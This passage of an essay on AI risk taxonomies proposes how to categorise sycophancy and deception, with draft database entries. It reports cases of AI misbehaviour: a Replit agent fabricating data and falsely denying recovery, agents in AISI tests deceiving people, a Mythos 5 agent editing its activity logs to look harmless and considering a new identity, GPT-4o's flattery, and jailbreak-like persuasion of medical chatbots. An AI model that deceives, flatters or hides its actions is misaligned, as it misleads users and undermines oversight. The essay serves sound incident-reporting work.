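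MIT's categories separate the two deception cases. Subdomain 7.1 includes AI that uses deception to "achieve other goals". This fits the AISI case, because AISI concluded that the agents deceived people as a by-product of pursuing their task. According to the OECD's summary, Replit's agent fabricated data "to cover up the error", which would also fit 7.1. But the published accounts don't establish why it produced the data. An unreliable coding agent might fill an empty database with made-up entries to get its program running again. Subdomain 7.3 is the safer label unless a log shows that the agent knew recovery was possible before denying it, which would be good evidence for 7.1.

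Effect-only labels also make sycophancy hard to count. Georgetown Law's *AI Sycophancy* (2025) lists eleven kinds of harm that reports and research have linked to sycophancy, including financial and medical harm, emotional dependence, delusions, and reinforced bias. A researcher would have to search the categories for all eleven to find the cases.

### Where two careful classifiers would disagree

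SycoEval-EM is the case that careful people are most likely to classify differently. A hospital might ask a security analyst and a patient safety officer to classify the same conversation separately. In it, a patient with a headache says they are terrified of having a brain tumor. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite first cites the evidence against a scan, but by the third exchange it has agreed to order one.

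Both would answer the coverage test's first question the same way, because no category on these lists describes a model that gives in to a user's wishes. They would disagree about the second question, whether there was an attacker.

The analyst has a decent argument that there was an attack. Peng and colleagues told the simulated patient to pursue a fixed goal, never accept a refusal and keep escalating. Some of its tactics rely on dubious claims, such as a supposed study in a medical journal. The simulated patient talked the model into breaking a rule in its instructions, much as a jailbreak would, and the paper uses the term "adversarial patient persuasion". The analyst would choose LLM Jailbreak in ATLAS and Prompt Injection in the OWASP list, whose 2026 definition includes input from legitimate users.

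The safety officer would reply that a frightened patient who asks for a scan is not an attacker. The paper supports this view too, since it calls the pressure "legitimate" and distinguishes it from intentional exploitation. The officer would record no ATLAS technique and classify the case as Misinformation under OWASP and Resilience/stability under AVID.

The results support the officer's view. An ATLAS technique describes a method of attack, so if this were a jailbreak, the choice of method should matter, but it hardly did. Models gave in between 35.1% and 39.3% of the time whichever tactic the patient used, and no two tactics differed significantly. Differences between models explained about 64% of the variation that remained after accounting for tactic and scenario. The hospital's choice of model is therefore the important fact, and a technique entry has no good place to record it.

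Still, the study doesn't completely settle the question, because every simulated patient applied pressure. It would help to know how often the same models agree when a patient asks once, politely, and accepts the answer. If they often order the scan anyway, "jailbreak" is clearly the wrong word, but if they almost never do, the analyst's case is stronger.

The opioid scenario is harder to classify. Some people lie to doctors to get opioids, and an attack label would be fair for them. Others really have back pain. Both groups might type identical messages, so the transcript would not show which label was correct. For a behavioral finding, it makes more sense to record that the model gives in to repeated requests and to mention misuse as one possible consequence.

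The analyst and the officer can write a useful report without agreeing on a label. They should state who the user was, what the user wanted and who would have been harmed. A later reader can then reclassify the case without repeating the study.

### What forced mappings do

Two papers from 2025 show how ill-fitting classifications can extend from a single filing to a whole mapping. *CIA+TA Risk Assessment for AI Reasoning Vulnerabilities* (Aydin, 2025) proposes seven categories of weakness in how AI systems reason and maps each to the OWASP LLM list and ATLAS. It maps one category, goal misalignment, to Excessive Agency in the 2025 OWASP list and to prompt injection and LLM Jailbreak in ATLAS.

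This is more reasonable in context than it looks in the table. Aydin studies how adversaries exploit a model's reasoning and defines goal misalignment narrowly, as a system's failure to reconcile conflicting objectives. An attacker could cause that with a prompt. But most people in AI safety use "misalignment" for a model whose goals or behavior differ from what its developers or users want, whatever the reason. Someone who copies the row without the definition will apply it to cases Aydin didn't have in mind.

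GPT-4o's sycophancy in April 2025 came from its training, and OpenAI responded by replacing the model and adding sycophancy tests to its release process. A team with similar evidence that looked up "goal misalignment" in this table would find two attacks and an entry about excessive permissions. It would naturally conclude that hostile prompts caused the problem, and that it should filter its inputs and restrict the model's tools. Neither step would have helped with GPT-4o, which flattered people who asked ordinary questions, without using any tools.

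Aydin's own results show why an ATLAS number is a poor guide to the remedy. The paper measures a defense by how much it reduces the success rate of attacks:

effectiveness = 1 − (success rate with the defense ÷ success rate without it)

A score of 1 means the defense stopped every attack, and 0 means it made no difference. The median score was 1.00 for identity confusion, in which a model adopts a role that overrides its limits, and 0.00 for goal misalignment. Yet Aydin maps both categories to the same prompt injection techniques. A team that chose its defenses by technique number might expect a defense that worked for one category to work for the other.

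Another of Aydin's categories could mislead the hospital in the SycoEval-EM example. Attention hijacking occurs when emotional framing overrides a model's analysis, which seems to describe the patient who fears a tumor. Aydin maps it to prompt injection and jailbreaks, so the hospital might decide to filter emotional language. But in Peng and colleagues' study, fear had a rate of 36.1% and worked no better than the other tactics. The filter would probably do little to stop unnecessary scans, and would make it harder for frightened patients to get the help they needed.

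The second paper, *Multi-Agent Framework for Threat Mitigation and Resilience in AI–Based Systems* (Foundjem, Tidjon and colleagues, 2025), collects 93 threats, with 26 from ATLAS, 12 from the AI Incident Database and 55 from research papers. It reportedly lists reward hacking as a family of attacks.

That label conflicts with how reward hacking usually happens. Foundjem and colleagues define a vulnerability as a flaw that "threat actors can exploit", and a threat as something that exploits such a flaw to damage or destroy an asset. Ordinary reward hacking involves no threat actor, because the developer rewards the wrong thing and the model learns to provide it.

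According to the New York Times, OpenAI's teams found that they had given too much weight in the GPT-4o update to conversations that users liked. Employees also blamed an automated tool that judged whether users were happy, which sometimes gave good marks to replies that expressed emotional closeness. Treating the update as an attack of this kind would lead a reader to look for someone who had tampered with the ratings. Better protection against fake ratings would have changed nothing, because the genuine ratings also favored flattery and OpenAI needed to change what it rewarded.

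ATLAS covers coordinated false ratings under training data poisoning. If a list also uses "reward hacking" for them, an investigator can't tell from the label whether to look for an intruder or review the company's own training decisions.

A forced mapping can still lead to a good remedy. Promptfoo treats the patients in SycoEval-EM as attackers, but it recommends training models to give well-reasoned, empathetic refusals, which addresses sycophancy itself. Peng and colleagues also suggest that developers may need to strengthen a model's general adherence to evidence instead of defending against specific tactics. Tighter permissions, the usual remedy for Excessive Agency, could have saved Lemkin's database but would not have stopped the agent from making false claims about it.

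The greater danger is that a developer will consider the problem solved too early. When someone reports a jailbreak, the developer can block the prompt, try it again and close the report once the prompt no longer works. If the hospital's vendor did this with the tumor conversation, the model might pass the retest and still order the scan when the next patient says their previous doctor always ordered one.

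## Whether to add a category for behavioral tendencies, and how to write one

The hospital would benefit from an entry in its lists for models that give in to their users. Whether editors should write one depends largely on what their list is for. Editors have good reasons to leave sycophancy out of an attack catalog, but those reasons are much weaker for a database of AI failures, where even a simple tag would make flattery and deception easier to find.

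### Whether a vulnerability needs an attacker

The usual objection is that tendencies aren't vulnerabilities. *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, 2024) quotes CVE's definition, which requires a weakness that someone can exploit to damage the confidentiality, integrity or availability of a component. NVIDIA relies on this definition when it argues that statistical behaviors don't qualify. A chatbot that praises a bad business plan leaks no data and keeps working normally.

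Cattell and colleagues accept this definition and conclude that AI needs another word. They propose "flaw", meaning any unexpected model behavior outside the intent and scope defined by the developer.

A 2025 proposal by Longpre and others on third-party disclosure also uses the term "flaw". *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) cites that proposal for a broader definition, in which a flaw is a set of conditions or behaviors that allow the violation of an explicit or implicit policy related to safety, security or other undesirable effects of using the system. A flaw can exist without malicious intent and before it has harmed anyone.

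The GPT-4o update of April 2025 was a flaw under both definitions. Ye and colleagues point out that OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, had included a section against sycophancy since February. If a company had no written rule about flattery, a sycophantic model would be harder to report under Cattell and colleagues' definition, but the model could still violate an implicit policy, such as the expectation that an adviser will mention a serious problem.

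Part of this dispute is about vocabulary. Longpre and colleagues define both "hazard" and "vulnerability" as a set of conditions that may lead to an incident, and say that safety engineers use one term and security professionals the other. AVID has paused new vulnerability entries until people agree on a definition.

Tendencies can also become vulnerabilities in the narrow sense. If a model like those in the SycoEval-EM study could write prescriptions, someone could exploit its readiness to agree to get opioids to sell. ATLAS already includes hallucinations on similar grounds. But an entry of this kind would cover only the drug seeker, not a frightened patient who talked the same model into an unnecessary scan.

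### Whether a longer list is harder to use

OWASP merged several proposed topics into existing entries in 2026 to avoid fragmenting its list. A Top 10 is useful partly because it leaves things out, and a developer with limited time may get more from ten broad entries than from forty narrow ones.

A broader database also creates work for the people who read the reports. Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that accepting every kind of flaw requires more structured information to tell the kinds apart. Some of the security researchers they consulted worried that near-identical reports with slightly different prompts could flood the system. Sycophancy would be especially prone to this, since almost any user could submit a conversation in which a chatbot praised them.

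FLARE-AI, the open-source reporting system that Longpre and colleagues built, accepts everything except child sexual abuse material, which it screens for with a question on its form. It sorts reports into incidents, security incidents, vulnerabilities and hazards, based on the reporter's answers about whether the flaw has already caused harm and whether someone with bad intent could use it. A report of a model's sycophancy rate, with no known victim and no obvious use to an attacker, would presumably be classed as a hazard.

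According to *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026), this means reporters don't have to choose between calling their finding a "vulnerability" and calling it an "incident". Many can't make that choice. Only six fields are required, although a detailed report can have up to 30.

Whether the sorting works at scale is still unknown. Longpre and colleagues consulted 49 experts from 32 organizations and had security researchers try early versions by reporting real flaws they had found. But they leave the system's effects on reporting rates and sorting speed to future research. When they announced the system in July 2026, it was a demo that delivered reports to only a few organizations.

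### When a rate becomes a defect

Another objection is that a sycophancy rate measures quality, and nobody has agreed on how much sycophancy is too much. Cattell and colleagues give the example of a spam filter, which everyone expects to miss some messages. A report of one missed email is therefore of little use, and even thousands of missed emails may require only new training data. A report becomes valuable if it describes an easy way to get messages past the filter.

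By this reasoning, Anthropic's finding of sycophancy in 9% of guidance conversations is like a spam filter's error rate. It could help the company improve its models, but it doesn't establish that anything is broken.

To allow such findings to be reported, Cattell and colleagues want developers to set the standard themselves in a model card, a document that describes what a model is for and how well it performs. One of their examples is a malware detector whose card gives a false negative rate of 0.1, meaning that it misses 10% of malicious files. A valid report has to show that the model violates its card. If the developer rejects the report, the person who filed it can appeal to an independent panel, which can ask the developer for data.

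This approach would work for sycophancy too. Suppose a card lists a model's sycophancy rate as no more than 5% of advice conversations, and an outside tester finds 7 cases in 100 conversations. A model with a true rate of 5% would produce at least 7 cases in about 23% of such tests, so the finding is weak evidence against the claim. It would produce 12 or more in less than 1% of tests, so 12 cases would be good grounds for a report. The sample also has to be representative, so asking only about relationships, where Anthropic found much more sycophancy, would not test the claim on the card.

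The weakness of this approach is that it rewards vague promises. Cattell and colleagues describe the card for one Mistral model as too sparse for their process. They would also let developers exclude known problems that they can't or won't fix within a year, so a company could exclude sycophancy. Longpre and colleagues refer to implicit policies, which makes this harder, but someone then has to decide what the implicit policy is. They acknowledge that this involves choosing which AI behavior is acceptable.

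Without a threshold, it is harder to justify calling a rate a defect than recording it. AVID's Measurement reports include a rate but no verdict on whether it is acceptable, so readers can apply their own standard. A threshold matters more when companies are expected to act on a list by fixing something or delaying a release.

### What goes uncounted

The main argument for including tendencies is that they hurt people even when no one attacks the system. Zhu and colleagues argue that coordinated disclosure should cover safety problems as well as security vulnerabilities. OWASP's incident data supports this, since misinformation ranked much higher among recorded incidents than in the vote. This is a reason for some list to cover sycophancy, but not necessarily ATLAS.

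Some academic researchers told Longpre and colleagues that sycophancy can seem minor in an individual case and still be severe at scale. Because of this feedback, reporters using FLARE-AI rate severity separately for individuals and for society. Deception can also seem minor in an individual case and be severe at scale. At the 1.6% rate that OpenAI measured for GPT-5.2 Thinking, a million replies would include about 16,000 deceptive ones, and perhaps none would seem worth reporting.

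A behavior without a category is also hard to count, and gaps can spread when one list is based on another. FLARE-AI bases its flaw categories on OWASP's Top 10 lists, so it will tend to lack a category for sycophancy unless someone adds one. Its code is open source, and organizations that use it can add their own categories.

A new category wouldn't produce reliable statistics by itself, since a rise in reports might only show that more people had heard of the category. But it would let researchers find the reports that exist.

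### What experts count as sycophancy

A category is useful only if different people apply it the same way. Ye and colleagues' work suggests that this will be difficult for sycophancy.

They began by reviewing 70 papers and sorting the behaviors that researchers had called sycophantic. Their taxonomy separates responses to the user's position from responses to the user as a person. A position can be a factual claim or an opinion, and a response to the person can concern their traits or emotions. The taxonomy also distinguishes explicit behavior, such as open praise, from implicit behavior, such as leaving out criticism. The table shows how many papers covered each combination, with some papers counted more than once.

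| | Factual claims | Opinions | Traits | Emotions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit | 44 | 30 | 12 | 11 |
| Implicit | 11 | 16 | 1 | 5 |

Most of this research is about models that openly agree with a user's claim or opinion. Only one paper covers implicit flattery of a person's traits, such as applying lower standards to their work.

Tests of different forms of sycophancy can give opposite results. SycEval, which checks whether models abandon factual answers when users object, ranked Gemini the most sycophantic model it tested. ELEPHANT, which looks at how models validate people who ask for advice, ranked Gemini the least. Both results could be correct, so a reader would learn very little from a database entry that listed only "high sycophancy".

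Ye and colleagues then surveyed 106 researchers who had published on sycophancy or a related subject. Of these, 47 had written one of the reviewed papers, 84% worked in academia and 68% in the United States. The respondents rated 24 short descriptions of model behavior from −3 (highly non-sycophantic) to +3 (highly sycophantic).

| Behavior | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Changes a correct answer to an incorrect one after the user objects | 2.13 |
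| Selects information to support the user's opinion | 1.75 |
| Gives the user unwarranted praise | 1.74 |
| Omits feedback that could hurt the user's feelings | 0.39 |
| Uses deferential language | 0.21 |
| Mirrors the user's communication style | −0.27 |
| Has a generally positive tone | −0.64 |

Almost all the experts (94.3%) agreed that sycophancy is a significant problem in current AI systems, but they agreed much less about what it is. They considered favoring the user's position sycophantic whether the model did so openly (an average rating of 1.13) or subtly (1.20). For behavior directed at the user as a person, explicit forms averaged 1.15 and implicit ones only 0.14.

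The survey's reliability figures show what this means for a database. A reliability of 1 would mean that the ratings perfectly distinguished more sycophantic behaviors from less sycophantic ones. The figure was 0.96 for the average of all 106 experts but only 0.184 for a single expert. A standard formula connects the two:

reliability of the average = *kr* ÷ (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

Here *r* is the reliability of one rater and *k* is the number of raters. With three raters, the result is about 0.40. Reaching 0.80 would take about 18 raters, and few databases could have 18 people check every record.

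Editors would probably do better than this with a written definition, which the survey's questionnaire didn't provide. Two members of Ye and colleagues' team independently sorted the 70 papers using the taxonomy and agreed on 88.3% of their decisions. Sorting papers is a different task from judging conversations, but the result suggests that written rules can help.

Some lawmakers have tried to avoid the problem by defining sycophancy in terms of its effects. A California bill on companion chatbots, SB 1119, describes "excessively sycophantic" behavior as likely to "subvert or impair the user's autonomy, decision making, or choice". This definition has the same drawback as an effect-only category, because threats or hidden prices could also impair a user's choices. Ye and colleagues point out that to comply, a company would first need to know which behaviors cause the impairment.

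### What the deception taxonomy separates

Shi and colleagues classify deception in four ways:

- **Goal-directedness:** Behavioral deception is a side effect of training. Strategic deception is chosen because it advances an objective.
- **Object:** A model can mislead people about the world, its confidence, its reasoning, its sources or its abilities. Strategic deception can also concern its future commitments or its objectives.
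- **Mechanism:** The model can state a falsehood (fabrication), leave out something relevant (omission) or mislead with true statements (pragmatic distortion).
- **Audience:** The deceived party can be a user, an evaluator or the developer who is training the model.

Shi and colleagues treat false claims about using tools as a misrepresentation of a model's abilities. GPT-5.2's claim to be working in the background is similar, so it would probably count as a fabrication about abilities, aimed at a user. It is much harder to tell whether the claim was behavioral or strategic.

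To show that deception is strategic, an investigator needs evidence that the system pursues an objective, that it represents misleading someone as a way to advance that objective, and that it selected the output for this reason. The same sentence can be behavioral deception in one case and strategic deception in another, and someone outside the company will rarely have enough evidence to tell which it is.

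This makes it hard to decide how broad a deception category should be. A category that required a strategy would have very few entries. Including all behavioral deception would bring in ordinary hallucinations, which Shi and colleagues count as deception, and the category would then largely duplicate the misinformation categories that many lists already have.

Shi and colleagues also applied their taxonomy to 50 benchmarks. All test fabrication, but only 18% test omission. Three touch on pragmatic distortion, but not as their main focus. Most benchmarks focus on deception of users (76%), and far fewer on deception of evaluators (16%) or of developers and the training process (6%).

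A database that imports automated test results, as AVID does, is likely to inherit these gaps. It could contain many records of false statements but hardly any of misleading omissions. Finding no records of such omissions would be poor evidence that they are rare.

### The trouble with "rogue"

OWASP's ASI10 sets a precedent for a deception category, but its title, Rogue Agents, is the kind of language that Melanie Mitchell says obscures human decisions. She also told Scientific American that AI systems have long found shortcuts that technically achieve a goal but violate their designers' intentions. She is more immediately worried about people who deliberately give capable agents the tools and access to cause harm.

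This objection applies more to the hacking in AISI's tests, which was the agents' task, than to the deception, which nobody had requested. Scientific American reports that when someone challenged the Mythos 5 agent, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered returning under a new identity.

An editor can record such behavior without suggesting that the agent had its own agenda. The title can name the behavior, and the entry can describe what people did to make it possible. In this case, AISI had turned off safeguards and had no dedicated monitoring. Ciaran Martin, the first head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, considers the lack of monitoring the common failure in several recent incidents of this kind.

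### A draft entry for sycophancy

This entry is an illustration, and no list has adopted it.

| Field | Illustrative text |
|---|---|
| Definition | The system agrees with, praises or accommodates a user more than the facts or the user's work justify, at the expense of accuracy or the user's interests. The behavior doesn't require an attacker or any intent. |
| Included | Abandoning a correct answer because the user objects; supporting a user's opinion or plan while leaving out serious problems; giving unwarranted praise. |
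| Excluded | Agreement that the evidence supports; accepting a valid correction; warmth, sympathy or a matching style that doesn't change the substance of the answer; flattery that the user requested, as in role-play. |
| Evidence needed | The model version, the number of conversations and the rate; a comparison that changes only the user's stated opinion or who wrote the work; whether the model favored the user's position or flattered the person. |
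| Relation to misinformation | Use both categories if the reply contains false or misleading information. Otherwise use only this one. |

The three included behaviors resemble the highest-rated descriptions in Ye and colleagues' table, and the exclusion for tone and style follows the lowest-rated ones. Valid corrections are less clear, because experts gave an almost neutral rating to a model that switched from a wrong answer to a right one. Perhaps they couldn't tell whether it had recognized its mistake or just given in. The comparison helps distinguish the two, because a model that just gives in will also abandon correct answers.

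The entry records which form of sycophancy occurred because the remedies may differ. Ye and colleagues cite research that found agreement and praise to be separable inside a model, so developers could adjust one without the other. Training a model to defend its factual answers might not reduce its flattery.

A borderline case tests the definition. Suppose a user shares a eulogy the night before a funeral and asks whether it sounds all right. The model calls it moving and doesn't mention that the middle section rambles, but it does mention the problem when a tester presents the same eulogy as a stranger's.

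The comparison shows that the model treats the user differently, but to qualify for the entry, the omission must also leave the user less accurately informed or harm their interests. The kinder answer may be better for a grieving person who wants reassurance, so this case probably doesn't qualify. It would qualify if the user had asked what to cut, because the model would have withheld the help they wanted. Editors will still disagree about some cases like this, which is another reason to ask for a rate over many conversations.

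A friendly tone shouldn't count as a case of sycophancy, but a filer could mention training for warmth as a possible cause. Ye and colleagues cite a study in which training models to be warm and empathetic made them substantially more sycophantic.

### A draft entry for deception

This entry is also an illustration. It is narrower than Shi and colleagues' definition so that it adds something to a list that already covers misinformation.

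| Field | Illustrative text |
|---|---|
| Definition | The system gives someone a false impression that conflicts with information available to it, such as a log of its actions, its written reasoning or its answer to the same question under other conditions. The behavior doesn't require an attacker or proof of a goal. |
| Included | False claims about the system's actions, sources, abilities or confidence; leaving out information that the person clearly needs; using true statements to mislead. |
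| Excluded | Mistakes, if nothing shows that the system had the correct information; fiction that everyone involved understands to be fiction; false messages that an attacker or operator told it to send; answers that change only to match the user's view, which belong under sycophancy. |
| Evidence needed | What the system said or omitted, and the information that conflicts with it; who was misled; how often this happens, if known; permissions, instructions or training that contributed; any evidence that the deception served a goal. |
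| Relation to misinformation | Use both categories if the system gave false or misleading information. Use only misinformation if nothing shows that the system had the correct information. |

Suppose a user asks a chatbot what a company's annual report says about its debts. The chatbot gives the correct figure from its training data without opening the report. Shi and colleagues describe a similar case as an omission about sources, because the user may assume the model consulted the document.

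The case qualifies if the chatbot says it has just checked the report, because the log shows it did not. The figure is right, so a fact-checker who looked only at the debts would find nothing wrong.

If the chatbot gives only the figure, whether the case fits this entry depends on what the user needed to know. Someone asking out of curiosity may not care where the number came from, and the case would be a poor fit. But if the user had uploaded the report and asked the chatbot to read it, failing to say that it hadn't would be deceptive. Because the classification depends so heavily on the words "clearly needs", an editor adopting this entry should include examples of both kinds.

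Outsiders who have only a transcript often could not supply the evidence this entry needs. Their reports would then belong under misinformation until the developer released more evidence.

### A new category or a tag

A tag is a label that editors add to a record without changing its category. A record about a chatbot that encouraged someone's delusions could keep MIT's label for overreliance and gain a tag for sycophancy. The record would then describe both the effect and the behavior. AVID's Taxonomy Library already supports this kind of labeling.

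Tags are quicker to introduce than categories and easier to correct. They don't displace an existing entry or force anyone to renumber a list. But editors may forget to add them, so a search might return 12 cases of sycophancy when the database contains more.

A category is much more visible than a database record. An entry in an OWASP Top 10 includes advice on prevention and reaches developers who would never search a database. Other tools also copy the categories, as FLARE-AI has done with OWASP's current ones. This reach also makes a badly defined category hard to withdraw.

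The history of software security supports starting small, because the field recorded cases for years before it had a standard way to classify their causes. Cattell and colleagues note that CVE began in 1999, while the CWE catalog of weakness types, which drew on earlier projects, was formally established only in the mid-2000s.

| Kind of list | Better option | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Attack catalog | Neither, unless attackers exploit the tendency | Each entry describes an attack |
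| Ranked risk list | A paragraph in an existing entry | The list has no individual records to tag |
| Vulnerability database | A tag now and perhaps a category later | Rates fit the format, but definitions are unsettled |
| Incident database | A tag | Existing labels already cover the harm |

A database's editors could test a tag before relying on it. Two of them could independently apply the draft definition to 100 chatbot records and publish how often they agreed. If they agreed on most cases and the tag proved common, that would be a good argument for adding a category. If they often disagreed, they could rewrite the definition before other organizations built tools around it.
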